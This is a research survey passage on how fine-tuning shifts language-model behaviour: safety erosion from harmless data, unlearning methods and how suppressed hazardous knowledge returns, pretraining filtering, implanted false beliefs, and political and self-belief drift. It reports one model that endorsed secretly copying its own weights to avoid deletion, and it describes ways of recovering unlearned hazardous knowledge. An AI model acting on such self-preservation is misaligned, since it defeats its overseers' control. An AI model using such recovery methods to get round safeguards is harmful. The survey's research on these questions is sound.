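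The theory assumes that *K* stays fairly stable, which is reasonable for short fine-tuning but not for pretraining. Huang and colleagues therefore limit their account of how unlearned knowledge returns to knowledge that fine-tuning installed. The theory could describe how an implanted claim about gravity fades, but it can't explain how pretraining made the inverse square law so secure. They also couldn't measure the forces in models of this size, so their experiments only check that behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

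### Which examples do the damage

If the content of new data matters, some training examples should do more harm than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for such examples by measuring each one's gradient, which indicates how training on it would change the weights. They fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers, choosing examples with the largest gradients, examples with gradients near the median, or a random selection. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, and each model's KL divergence from its pretrained and aligned versions.

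| Model | Examples | Unsafe answers | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medium gradients | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest gradients | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium gradients | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

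Before this training, the rates of unsafe answers were 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama. Examples with large gradients did the most damage and left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. Evidence on the direction of the gradients is weaker. In the last layer, larger gradients pointed slightly more towards the pretrained weights, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41 in the parts that showed the effect most clearly. The middle layers showed no such relation.

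An audit of 10,000 Dolly examples suggests a more ordinary cause, which is that the most damaging examples had short answers. Answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group, 54.6 in the medium group and 201.7 in the low group. Many of the high-gradient examples were classification tasks and short factual questions, to which the aligned model would have written a longer reply. Training on them may have taught the models to answer briefly and immediately, which would make refusals less likely. The lengths are also evidence against explanations based on the amount of training text, since the high-gradient group probably contained only about a fifth as much answer text as the medium group.

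Bach and colleagues turned the finding into a training method. The method discards examples with an unusually high or low loss from each batch, then keeps only those with gradients closest to the median, about 20% of the batch. They trained three models on four tasks in a row (general instructions, arithmetic, medical questions and reading comprehension) and averaged the rate of unsafe answers over the four stages. The method lowered this average from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% in Qwen3 4B. Selecting examples at random lowered it only to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so the benefit didn't come just from training on less data. Capping the size of the gradients instead of removing examples lowered it to 31.2% in Qwen 2.5.

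Average task performance stayed level in Llama and rose by about two points in Qwen 2.5 and four in Qwen3. Selection increased the computation required by 51%. The results varied widely between stages, especially in Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety even better but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

The same filter might protect an implanted claim during later training, though Bach and colleagues tested only safety, truthfulness and general abilities. It would work poorly for implanting an implausible claim, because documents for such a claim tend to produce large gradients, and the filter would probably discard the ones that state the claim most directly.

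## Hiding knowledge and removing it

Removing knowledge from a model is the opposite of implanting a claim. A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the knowledge, or may still store it without expressing it. The difference matters most when other people can train the model further, because training can bring back knowledge that the weights still store.

### The model that never saw the material

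Suppose a company trained a model on a set of documents *D* and now has to remove a part of it, *F*, for example leaked medical records. The company could train a new model from scratch on everything except *F*. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean producing a model that nobody can tell apart from this retrained one. Since training involves chance, they compare the range of models that each procedure would produce:

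Dist(unlearned models, models retrained without *F*) ≤ τ

Dist is a chosen measure of difference, in weights or in behaviour, and τ is the largest difference that still counts as success.

The standard covers how a model learns as well as what it outputs. If a little unrelated training brings the records back in the unlearned model but not in the retrained one, the unlearned model still contained them. Its knowledge was suppressed, meaning it stayed in the weights without being expressed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a 2026 survey, classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression and describes removal that withstands an attacker with access to the weights as an open challenge.

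A model that refuses every question about the records can fail this standard, because some of the same information may appear elsewhere in *D*. The retrained model could then still answer questions about it, and so should the unlearned one. The standard also covers skills, so if *F* contained worked solutions that made the model better at mathematics in general, the unlearned model should lose that improvement too.

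Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large model without the data it is meant to forget, so most studies have no retrained model for comparison. TOFU, a widely used test, avoids this cost by using 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns about these authors in a short round of fine-tuning, which researchers can repeat without the ones it is meant to forget.

### What unlearning methods optimise

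Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) writes in this general form:

forget loss + λ · retain loss

The first term makes the model worse on the unwanted material. The second keeps it good at everything else, and λ sets the balance.

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, uses only a forget loss, which is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed:

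forget loss = Σ log *p*(token)

Minimising this makes each token of the unwanted text less likely. In the earlier single-score model, the downward push is 1 − *p*, so it grows from 0.5 to 0.999 as the answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.001. The training has no built-in stopping point, and it can damage the rest of the model. A variant called gradient difference adds ordinary training on retained data.

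Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the unwanted answer as one that a user rejected. Unlike the preference training it derives from, it needs no preferred answer to put in its place, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains. If *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the forget loss is

(2/β) · ln(1 + *r*^β)

where β controls how soon the push fades. With β = 1, NPO initially pushes as hard as gradient ascent. Once the answer is 100 times less likely than before, it pushes only about 2% as hard, which limits the damage.

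Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. *DETER* (2026) describes it as steering the activations for unwanted text towards a random vector while preserving those for retained text. With *h* for the activations, *h*₀ for their original values, *u* for the random vector, and *c* and α as fixed numbers, the loss is

‖*h*(unwanted) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(retained) − *h*₀(retained)‖²

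All three methods reward a model for failing to produce or process certain text, and a model can fail in this way while its knowledge stays intact. RMU models seem to react partly to vocabulary. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in general-knowledge questions with a term common in the unlearned material. The correct answers stayed the same, but the RMU model's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. The accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO hardly changed.

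### Knowledge that comes back

Hu and colleagues made this test for BLUR, a benchmark that also measures how much unlearned knowledge returns after harmless training. They fine-tuned unlearned models on closely related text, more general text and meaningless filler ("Lorem ipsum"). None of these texts contained the answers to the test questions. The table shows the share of words in the original model's answer that the fine-tuned model's answer repeats in the same order. The models had been unlearned with gradient ascent.

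| Unlearned subject | Before further training | After related text | After general text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous science | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that training on more closely related text brings back more knowledge. The results for famous people fit this poorly, because text about popular car brands (the "general text") worked almost as well as text about films and celebrities. Training on filler also lowered the score for famous people, although Hu and colleagues write in their summary that further training always raised it.

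In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues point out that the sets of text in BLUR differed in size, so some models received more training than others. When they trained every model for the same number of steps and took its best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than their topic.

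To separate the two, they made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then asked it for those authors' full names. One question gave a birthplace, Kuwait City, and a date of birth in 1956, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Before asking, they trained copies of the model on one of two sets of harmless questions. The first set shared the topic, with questions about the same authors' birthplaces or occupations. The second shared the form, with questions about the full names of other authors. They measured similarity of form as

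1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other) / (length of the longer sentence)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

The second set brought back far more names with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors restored none of the names, while a few steps on other authors' names restored some. This is surprising because only the questions about the same authors contained the missing names.

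Yoon and colleagues explain the result by looking at which words unlearning had suppressed. Every answer about a name began with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning suppressed these shared words strongly and the names less. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the model then produced the name again. So after unlearning, the model still stored the name but had lost its usual way of starting the answer.

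The remedy was to reword the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning. This halved their similarity to the questions about other authors, and no names came back after 50 steps of unlearning. The average score on authors the model was supposed to remember was also higher, at 0.31 instead of 0.16. Variety helped here much as it helped synthetic documents implant a claim. However, the model had learned about these authors in one round of fine-tuning, from questions with a rigid format. Knowledge from pretraining comes in many more forms, so rewording may help less there.

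Unlearning one subject can partly restore another that the model unlearned earlier. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 model forget school biology, then chemistry, then physics. Accuracy on biology fell from 64% to 36%, then rose to 41% after the model unlearned chemistry and 45% after it unlearned physics. In most layers, the changes that unlearned chemistry opposed those that unlearned biology. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the rise may be a return to ordinary guessing.

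### Suppression inside the network

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for suppression in individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers in a layer's activations. They estimated a neuron's influence on an answer as

influence = *h* · ∂*P*/∂*h*

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability of the answer. A positive influence makes the answer more likely. If unlearning removed knowledge, the positive influences should shrink. In most of the unlearned Llama 3.2 models, they shrank less than the negative influences grew. Unlearning had left much of the machinery that produced the answer in place and added neurons that worked against it.

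The researchers then tested whether the answers would return, using three-option questions about celebrities. They chose questions that the unlearned model got wrong, so its accuracy started at 0%, and trained the model on 1,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. Across six existing unlearning methods, accuracy rose to between 14% and 33% in Llama 3.2 and between 18% and 64% in Qwen 2.5.

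Most of this recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that knew nothing and guessed again would get about a third of the questions right. Only the 64% for gradient ascent in Qwen is far above that level. The researchers also reported the highest score that each model reached. Results were stronger when they retrained models on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested them on the rest. In Llama, accuracy then reached 68% after gradient ascent and 53% after RMU, but only 18% after NPO.

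Activations in the middle layers give independent evidence that the model retains the knowledge. After unlearning with gradient difference, the activations in some layers favoured the right answer over a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. A model with no information about the answer would do so about 50% of the time, unless the researchers tested only questions it had already got wrong. A model can avoid the right answer this consistently only if it retains information about which answer is right.

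Yang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on the growth of negative influences. After the same further training, these models scored between 5% and 29%, which is no better than guessing.

### Could the test have taught the answer?

If a model answers correctly after unlearning and further training, it may have recovered old knowledge or learned something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests can't distinguish the two. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before the TOFU benchmark's fictional authors were invented, on multiple-choice questions about some of those authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the others, whom it had never encountered, presumably because it had learned what kind of option tends to be right.

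Prompts can supply information too. One well-known experiment searches for a string of 100 tokens that gets a model to give unlearned biology answers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Encoding the right answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. The string could therefore hold all the answers recovered, though the search used fewer than ten questions and so had little chance to encode answers to the rest. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that prompts can supply answers. The researchers found a string using a copy of a model, where the copy had memorised the test, and then gave the string to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 40% to 54%.

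The results also depend on how answers are scored. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model chose the right letter for 53.9% of the questions but wrote the right answer for only 26.3%. Fine-tuning also restored the model's ability to choose the right letter far better than it restored the probability of the answer's text, especially after NPO. Knowledge usually returned after fewer examples when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. Feng and colleagues infer that whether a test succeeds may depend on knowing how the unlearning was done.

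That last point concerns how easily an outsider could recover the knowledge, rather than whether the model still stores it. If training on data that don't contain an answer brings the answer back, the model must have stored it, even if only one format works. A failure to recover it is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because another format might have worked. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the choice of recovery test can change how methods compare.

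The objection does not undermine the result for the invented authors, because the model had to write a full name exactly, and nobody can guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" from the names of other authors. The BLUR scores are more doubtful because they count shared words, and a model can recover the usual phrasing of an answer without recovering the fact. The strings found by searching are little evidence of what the model has stored.

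For knowledge from pretraining, the best evidence comes from a comparison with models that never had it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained some models without texts on certain hazardous areas of biology. They trained another on everything and then suppressed the same knowledge with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text produces activations unrelated to the original ones. They then fine-tuned all the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned, while the models pretrained without the texts did not improve. If the articles or the test format had supplied the answers, both kinds of model should have improved. Filtering also removed related biology that might have helped a model use a hint, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it comes close to the standard that Yoon, Jun and No propose.

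### Leaving material out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from a list of 6,178 technical terms. The strict version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, or 8.4% of the main pretraining documents. A milder version discarded such documents only if a small classifier also flagged them. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

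The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself, leaving out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second format, the model never saw the options together, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each answer's text.

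| Training data | Options shown | Options scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict filter, milder in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the model couldn't compare answer options, filtering reduced its accuracy to chance (25%), with almost no loss of general ability. When it could see the options, its accuracy stayed about ten points above chance, because it either retained some knowledge or could still use shortcuts.

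The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing material. This is more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is still not a large amount.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using the knowledge when a document in the prompt supplies it. Circuit breaking made this harder, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a document. Developers have to decide what to filter out before the most expensive stage of training, and can't apply the method to a finished model. Filtering also seems to suit precise knowledge better than general tendencies such as toxicity.

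A model can become even harder to teach than one that never saw the material. *DETER* used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to 1 billion weights, both filtering the data and suppressing the topic throughout pretraining. These models learned the topic much less readily than models with filtering alone or RMU. A developer may want this resistance to learning, but it goes beyond removal, which only requires that the model not know the material.

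### Overwriting with falsehoods

A developer can also replace true knowledge with something false instead of leaving a gap. The retrained model would have no reason to believe the falsehood, so overwriting isn't removal in the strict sense. It could still protect people if the false version reliably replaced the true one.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a large scale. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of pretraining for their filtered models. The false papers seemed to slow later learning of the true material slightly, but they gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and scores on the biology test often went up.

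The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test, and that rewriting each paper separately failed to create a coherent false belief. If two papers falsify the same fact in different ways, the model has no consistent claim to learn. The results of Slocum and colleagues support this second explanation, since their documents all followed one description of a false world, and removing contradictions substantially strengthened belief.

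This experiment also did not test displacement, because the filtered models had little true knowledge to displace. Churina and colleagues did train models against facts the models already knew. Those models gave false answers at most about 64% of the time, even when nearly all the new texts were false. For hazardous knowledge, a model that still sometimes gives the true answer may not be safe enough.

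Synthetic documents can work better, but only if the false claim is plausible enough for the model to adopt, as with the false Kansas result. An altered temperature in an obscure laboratory procedure might be plausible enough, but an altered law of physics probably wouldn't be.

### Why connected knowledge is harder to remove

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the inverse square law. Gradient ascent might stop the model from stating it, and a filter might remove every text that does. But the model would still know Kepler's third law, which says that the square of a planet's orbital period *T* grows with the cube of its distance *r* from the Sun:

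*T*² = *kr*³

It would also know that anything moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². Substituting the first formula into the second gives

acceleration = 4π²*r* / (*kr*³) = (4π²/*k*) · 1/*r*²

A model that has lost the inverse square law can derive it in one line of algebra from Kepler's third law and the formula for circular motion. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of those as well, and engineers use the second to design centrifuges and fairground rides. Dustin Johnson's decision to join LIV Golf is harder to recover once the reports of it are removed, because little else that a model knows implies it.

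Meeting the counterfactual standard is therefore a different aim from removing the knowledge itself, although the two coincide for the golf fact. A model retrained without any text that states the inverse square law could still derive it, so an unlearned model that derives it meets the standard. Someone who wants the knowledge itself gone has to remove everything that implies it and decide where to stop. Yoon, Jun and No ask whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Hu and colleagues ask whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine, an ordinary medical question about a toxin that could also be used as a weapon.

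Connections also make the two terms of the unlearning loss conflict. In the gravity case, the retained data would include satellite calculations and simulation code that rely on the law. The forget term makes the model less likely to state the law, while the retain term rewards it for predicting text that depends on the law. The easiest way to satisfy both is to suppress the law, blocking it when a user asks directly but leaving it available for calculation.

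Finding the relevant texts is difficult even for something as self-contained as a song. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested requests to make models stop reproducing particular songs and books in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*. The words of such works may be scattered through quotations and near-duplicates. Unlearning texts found by searching gave very different results across models and methods, and did not suppress only the requested work. The texts from which a model learns a physical law would be harder to find, because many of them never mention the law.

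These results support the argument only indirectly, and common facts differ from obscure ones in more than their connections. For a direct test, researchers could invent facts, some of which follow from others and some of which stand alone, and train a model on the same number of documents about each. They could then use the same method to make the model unlearn both kinds, and compare it with a model trained without them.

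## Political stances, preferences and beliefs about the self

Models' political stances, preferences and descriptions of themselves seem to change after much less training than their beliefs about matters of fact, such as gravity, golf and the Kansas vote. Slocum and colleagues generally needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to make a model believe a false claim, while other researchers have shifted a model's politics with 50 short answers. Stances may really be easier to change than factual beliefs, but the difference could also come from the format of the training data, how firmly the model held its earlier answer, or how researchers measure change.

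### Beliefs about the self

The theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, developed by the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, traces people's reactions to core beliefs about themselves, such as that they are incapable. These beliefs are supposed to shape what people notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained only on immediate reactions would change in these other ways too.

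The researchers took 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, and had GPT-4o write first-person reactions as someone who held one of six core beliefs: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. GPT-4o wrote about 343 short replies per belief, of which at most 1.2% contained a word naming the belief. The researchers then trained a separate adapter on the replies for each belief in each of ten open models, which had 1.7 billion to 70 billion weights.

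Clinicians wrote the test, a questionnaire with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for each belief. The reply with the highest average log-probability per token counted as the model's choice. Five parts of the questionnaire covered topics that were not in the training: descriptions of the self, rules for living, ways of coping, what the person notices or remembers, and explanations of events. Before training, models chose a given belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average, because they chose one of six replies in each situation. After training on that belief, the rate rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, to between 31% and 41%, in all ten models.

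Training affected the specific belief as well as the general tone of the replies. When a model chose a reply with the same tone as its trained belief, negative or positive, the reply matched that specific belief in 46% to 52% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

Training also affected tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Wu and colleagues gave models factual questions with "I don't know" as an added option. On questions that both versions answered correctly without that option, models trained to be "incapable" chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to be "capable". They can't have been copying a stock phrase, since "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of the 343 training replies. The "incapable" models were also more likely to stop trying after being told that their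 answer to a mathematics problem was wrong. Both comparisons are between two trained versions, so they don't show how much each kind of training contributed to the gap.

It is less clear that the models acquired a belief about themselves in particular. When the researchers rewrote the questionnaire to be about a man called Sam or a stranger called Jordan, the answers shifted by similar amounts, so the models may have learned a view of people in general. They also learned it while playing "an ordinary person talking with a counselor". That role accounts for only part of the shift, since between 44% and 88% of it remained with no system prompt or with a standard assistant prompt.

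A further check weakens the questionnaire result. Wu and colleagues scored every reply again after the instruction "Say something" and subtracted that score, to remove any tendency to favour a reply regardless of context. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and no longer favoured the trained belief over others of the same tone. The correction may be too strict, because a person who feels incapable might say so unprompted. Still, it makes the "I don't know" result the better evidence. Nobody argued with these models or showed them evidence of their competence, so it is unknown how robust their trained beliefs are. The golf and gravity claims differed in this respect.

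### How political stances spread

Political training spreads to other topics in a similar way. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on slanted answers about one topic and tested it on six. The table gives the share of the model's answers that leaned right.

| Training answers | Guns | Economy | Immigration | Race | Science | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
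| Right-leaning, on guns | 88% | 55% | 39% | 31% | 22% | 18% |
| Right-leaning, on the economy | 68% | 90% | 50% | 54% | 36% | 36% |
| Left-leaning, on guns | 0% | 1% | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on material that a company might plausibly use. It consisted of 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose that favoured either free markets or left-leaning policies. The answers were factually defensible and mentioned no parties or politicians. A judge then scored the models' replies on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average, the left-leaning model's score rose by 0.168 and the right-leaning model's fell by 0.186.

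Material that was less political still had most of this effect. With 62 practical questions about matters such as pricing and investment, the shift was about three quarters as large. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, produced 90% of the leftward shift. One hundred answers about musical taste also moved models' politics, to the right if the answers praised country music and to the left if they praised pop, indie and hip-hop.

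Tone also mattered. Rewriting the economics answers in the friendly style of an ordinary assistant weakened the effect. In a test outside politics, the researchers trained one model on accurate food-safety advice and another on the same advice in the voice of a wellness magazine. The second model became more credulous about health and science. It scored 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1 for pushing back against users' dangerous delusions, compared with 0.74 for the original model. The model seems to have inferred what kind of person would write such answers, then answered other questions as that person might.

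In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a network that carry a stance from one topic to another. They trained left- and right-leaning versions of four models on each of six topics and compared the activations of individual neurons. About 4% of neurons had strongly different activations in the two versions on all six topics, and another 0.65% did on only one topic. Copying the first group's activations from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. Copying the second group's activations mainly moved answers on the topic where those neurons differed.

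They then froze the general neurons during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, their average measure of spread to other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42, while the model's stance on the trained topic still changed. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce the spread. The paper describes the benefit as 20%, apparently referring to the 0.21 drop in the score. That drop is about a third of the original spread, so most of the spread must come from something other than the general neurons.

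Narrow training can push a model in an unexpected direction. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and another to name teams from the South. Each training set had about 100 examples, with only a team name as the answer. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. When asked to rate nine political statements and causes from 0 to 9, both models gave different ratings from the original, but their ratings shifted in similar ways. Both gave more support to the right to bear arms and to abortion.

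The training may have only taught the models to voice opinions, which the original model usually declines to do, or it may have made them less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their most unusual ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense, and one explanation began "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A paragraph on country music gives a model much more information about its author than a bare team name does, which might be why Graham and colleagues saw opposite shifts where Terry saw none.

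### Preferences that move by themselves

Terry had no control model trained on neutral answers. Such a control is needed because neutral training can also shift a model's answers. When Wu and colleagues trained models on unemotional replies to the same everyday situations, choices of "worthy" rose by 14 to 24 points. In Graham and colleagues' study, even a model trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original.

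Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured this kind of drift. They fine-tuned five models, with 1.5 billion to 8 billion weights, on number sequences or solutions to mathematics problems that a copy of the same model had written without any instruction about animals. Throughout training, they tracked the probability that the model would name a particular animal as its favourite. These probabilities rose and fell irregularly but changed little on average. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 for the mathematics problems and 0.87 for the number sequences.

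This might suggest that strong preferences are less stable than weak ones, but there is a simpler explanation. If training nudges an animal's log-odds up or down by a small amount δ, its probability *p* changes by about

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*) · δ

A nudge of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.30 by 0.021 but a probability of 0.01 by only 0.001. Equal nudges would therefore make the more popular animal's probability fluctuate about 20 times as much. A fact that a model holds with a probability of 0.99 would also move by only 0.001. Preferences may seem unstable partly because they lie in the middle of the scale, where probabilities move most easily.

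Training data can also push a model's preferences in a chosen direction without mentioning them. When the copy that wrote the number sequences had been told to love a certain animal, training on its numbers raised that animal's probability by an average of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.03 for neutral numbers. The effect varied widely between models, with one gaining 9.1 points and another losing 0.2. The researchers reduced the average rise to 0.2 points by penalizing departures from the original model's predictions, most heavily early in training.

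### Conversations and documents

Most of the political and personal training used short exchanges in which the model gives the answer, whereas Slocum and colleagues used articles and textbook pages. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested both kinds of training. The researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, and on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The conversations shifted answers to political questions, with weaker effects on more distant questions, and changed behaviour on a separate test of gender bias. The documents changed the sentiment of answers about their own subjects, but not answers to loosely related questions or behaviour on other tasks.

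The researchers conclude that stated preferences affect a model's actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts. But the two kinds of training also covered different subjects, and a liberal or conservative outlook is related to gender, perhaps more directly than the gig economy is related to the tasks chosen for it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of conversational training from the effect of political subject matter.

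*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented research consortium that finds, in 2027, that certain advanced language models are moral persons. The trained model scored high on most of Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth. In its answers about an AI system that had stolen money from its user, sympathy for the system rose from almost nothing to 38%. Describing the consortium in the prompt, instead of training on the documents, raised sympathy further.

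In some conversations, the trained model then applied the claim to itself. When another model interviewed it about AI welfare, it described itself as a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion, even though the consortium's finding covered only 11 other systems. Yet in five workplace scenarios, including one in which it had to delete another AI system, it behaved much like the original model. With four or five conversations per scenario, small differences would have been hard to see. The author suspects that the belief needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to affect the model's behavior.

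The cleanest evidence on format comes from Wu and colleagues, who presented identically worded reactions in four ways: as the model's own replies, as the thoughts of a man called Sam, as entries in the model's record of its own thoughts, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows the average shift, in percentage points, on the untrained parts of the questionnaire.

| Presentation | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
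|---|---|---|---|
| Own reply | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thought | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet example | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Format alone changed the effect by up to a factor of two. The difference seems to come from whether the model produces the reaction as its own turn in a conversation, though the worksheets still kept more than half of the effect. The worksheet examples weren't harder to learn, since the models had learned to predict the sentences about equally well in every format. Writing in the first person doesn't explain the difference either, because the thought record was in the first person and did worse than the reports about Sam.

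If stances do change more readily than facts, there are at least four possible reasons. Training texts may contain conflicting stances, stances may have fewer logical ties to other beliefs, there may be no settled answer for the model to return to, or researchers may have used a more effective training format for stances than for facts.

### Choosing among positions already learned

A model's training data contains many arguments for and against gun control, but few if any for an inverse cube law. Fine-tuning may therefore only have to make one of the positions on gun control more likely, rather than build a new one.

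The pretraining texts do contain both left-leaning and right-leaning views. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled hundreds of thousands of documents from the pretraining data of three open model families and used language models to classify them. They found that 3.1% to 4.5% of the documents leaned left and 1.4% to 2.2% leaned right, which made left-leaning documents 1.7 to 2.6 times as common. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated at 0.88 with the models' stances, and most models showed this link before they were trained as assistants. A correlation across eight issues can't prove that the texts caused the stances, but it is what we would expect if they did.

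Prompting gives more direct evidence that the model already associated views on economics with views on other matters. Graham and colleagues put five of their training examples in the original model's prompt and asked about other subjects. The answers moved in the same direction as after fine-tuning, though usually much less. For beliefs about the self, describing a character in the prompt also shifted models towards the belief throughout the questionnaire.

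So there is good evidence that training selects among positions a model has already learned, but it is still conjecture that stances are easy to change because the texts disagree about them. One result suggests that how common a position is in the texts matters. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the leftward shift remained clear in all ten categories of questions, but the rightward shift, towards the rarer position, remained clear in only two. However, the assistant data may itself have leaned left.

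If this explanation is right, a belief's subject does not itself determine how easily fine-tuning changes it. Fine-tuning should change a belief about a disputed fact, such as the date of a poorly documented battle, as easily as a political stance. A value that almost every text expresses should be as hard to change as the belief in gravity.

### Ties of logic and ties of association

Fine-tuning might change a model's political stances more easily than its beliefs about physics, because a change in one stance needn't conflict with the others. A person can support gun control and oppose immigration without contradiction, whereas a false claim about gravity conflicts with the rest of physics.

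Stances have strong statistical ties to one another. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) asked GPT-4o how closely attitudes go together in people. Even for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, GPT-4o's estimates correlated at 0.72 with real survey results, though it tended to exaggerate the links. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model with 1 billion weights to reproduce the spread of answers in American opinion surveys, and found that the effect on other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics.

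Some of these connections have no logical basis. The GPT-4.1 models trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose the right-hand option in questions about physical directions. They picked "starboard" over "port" about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model.

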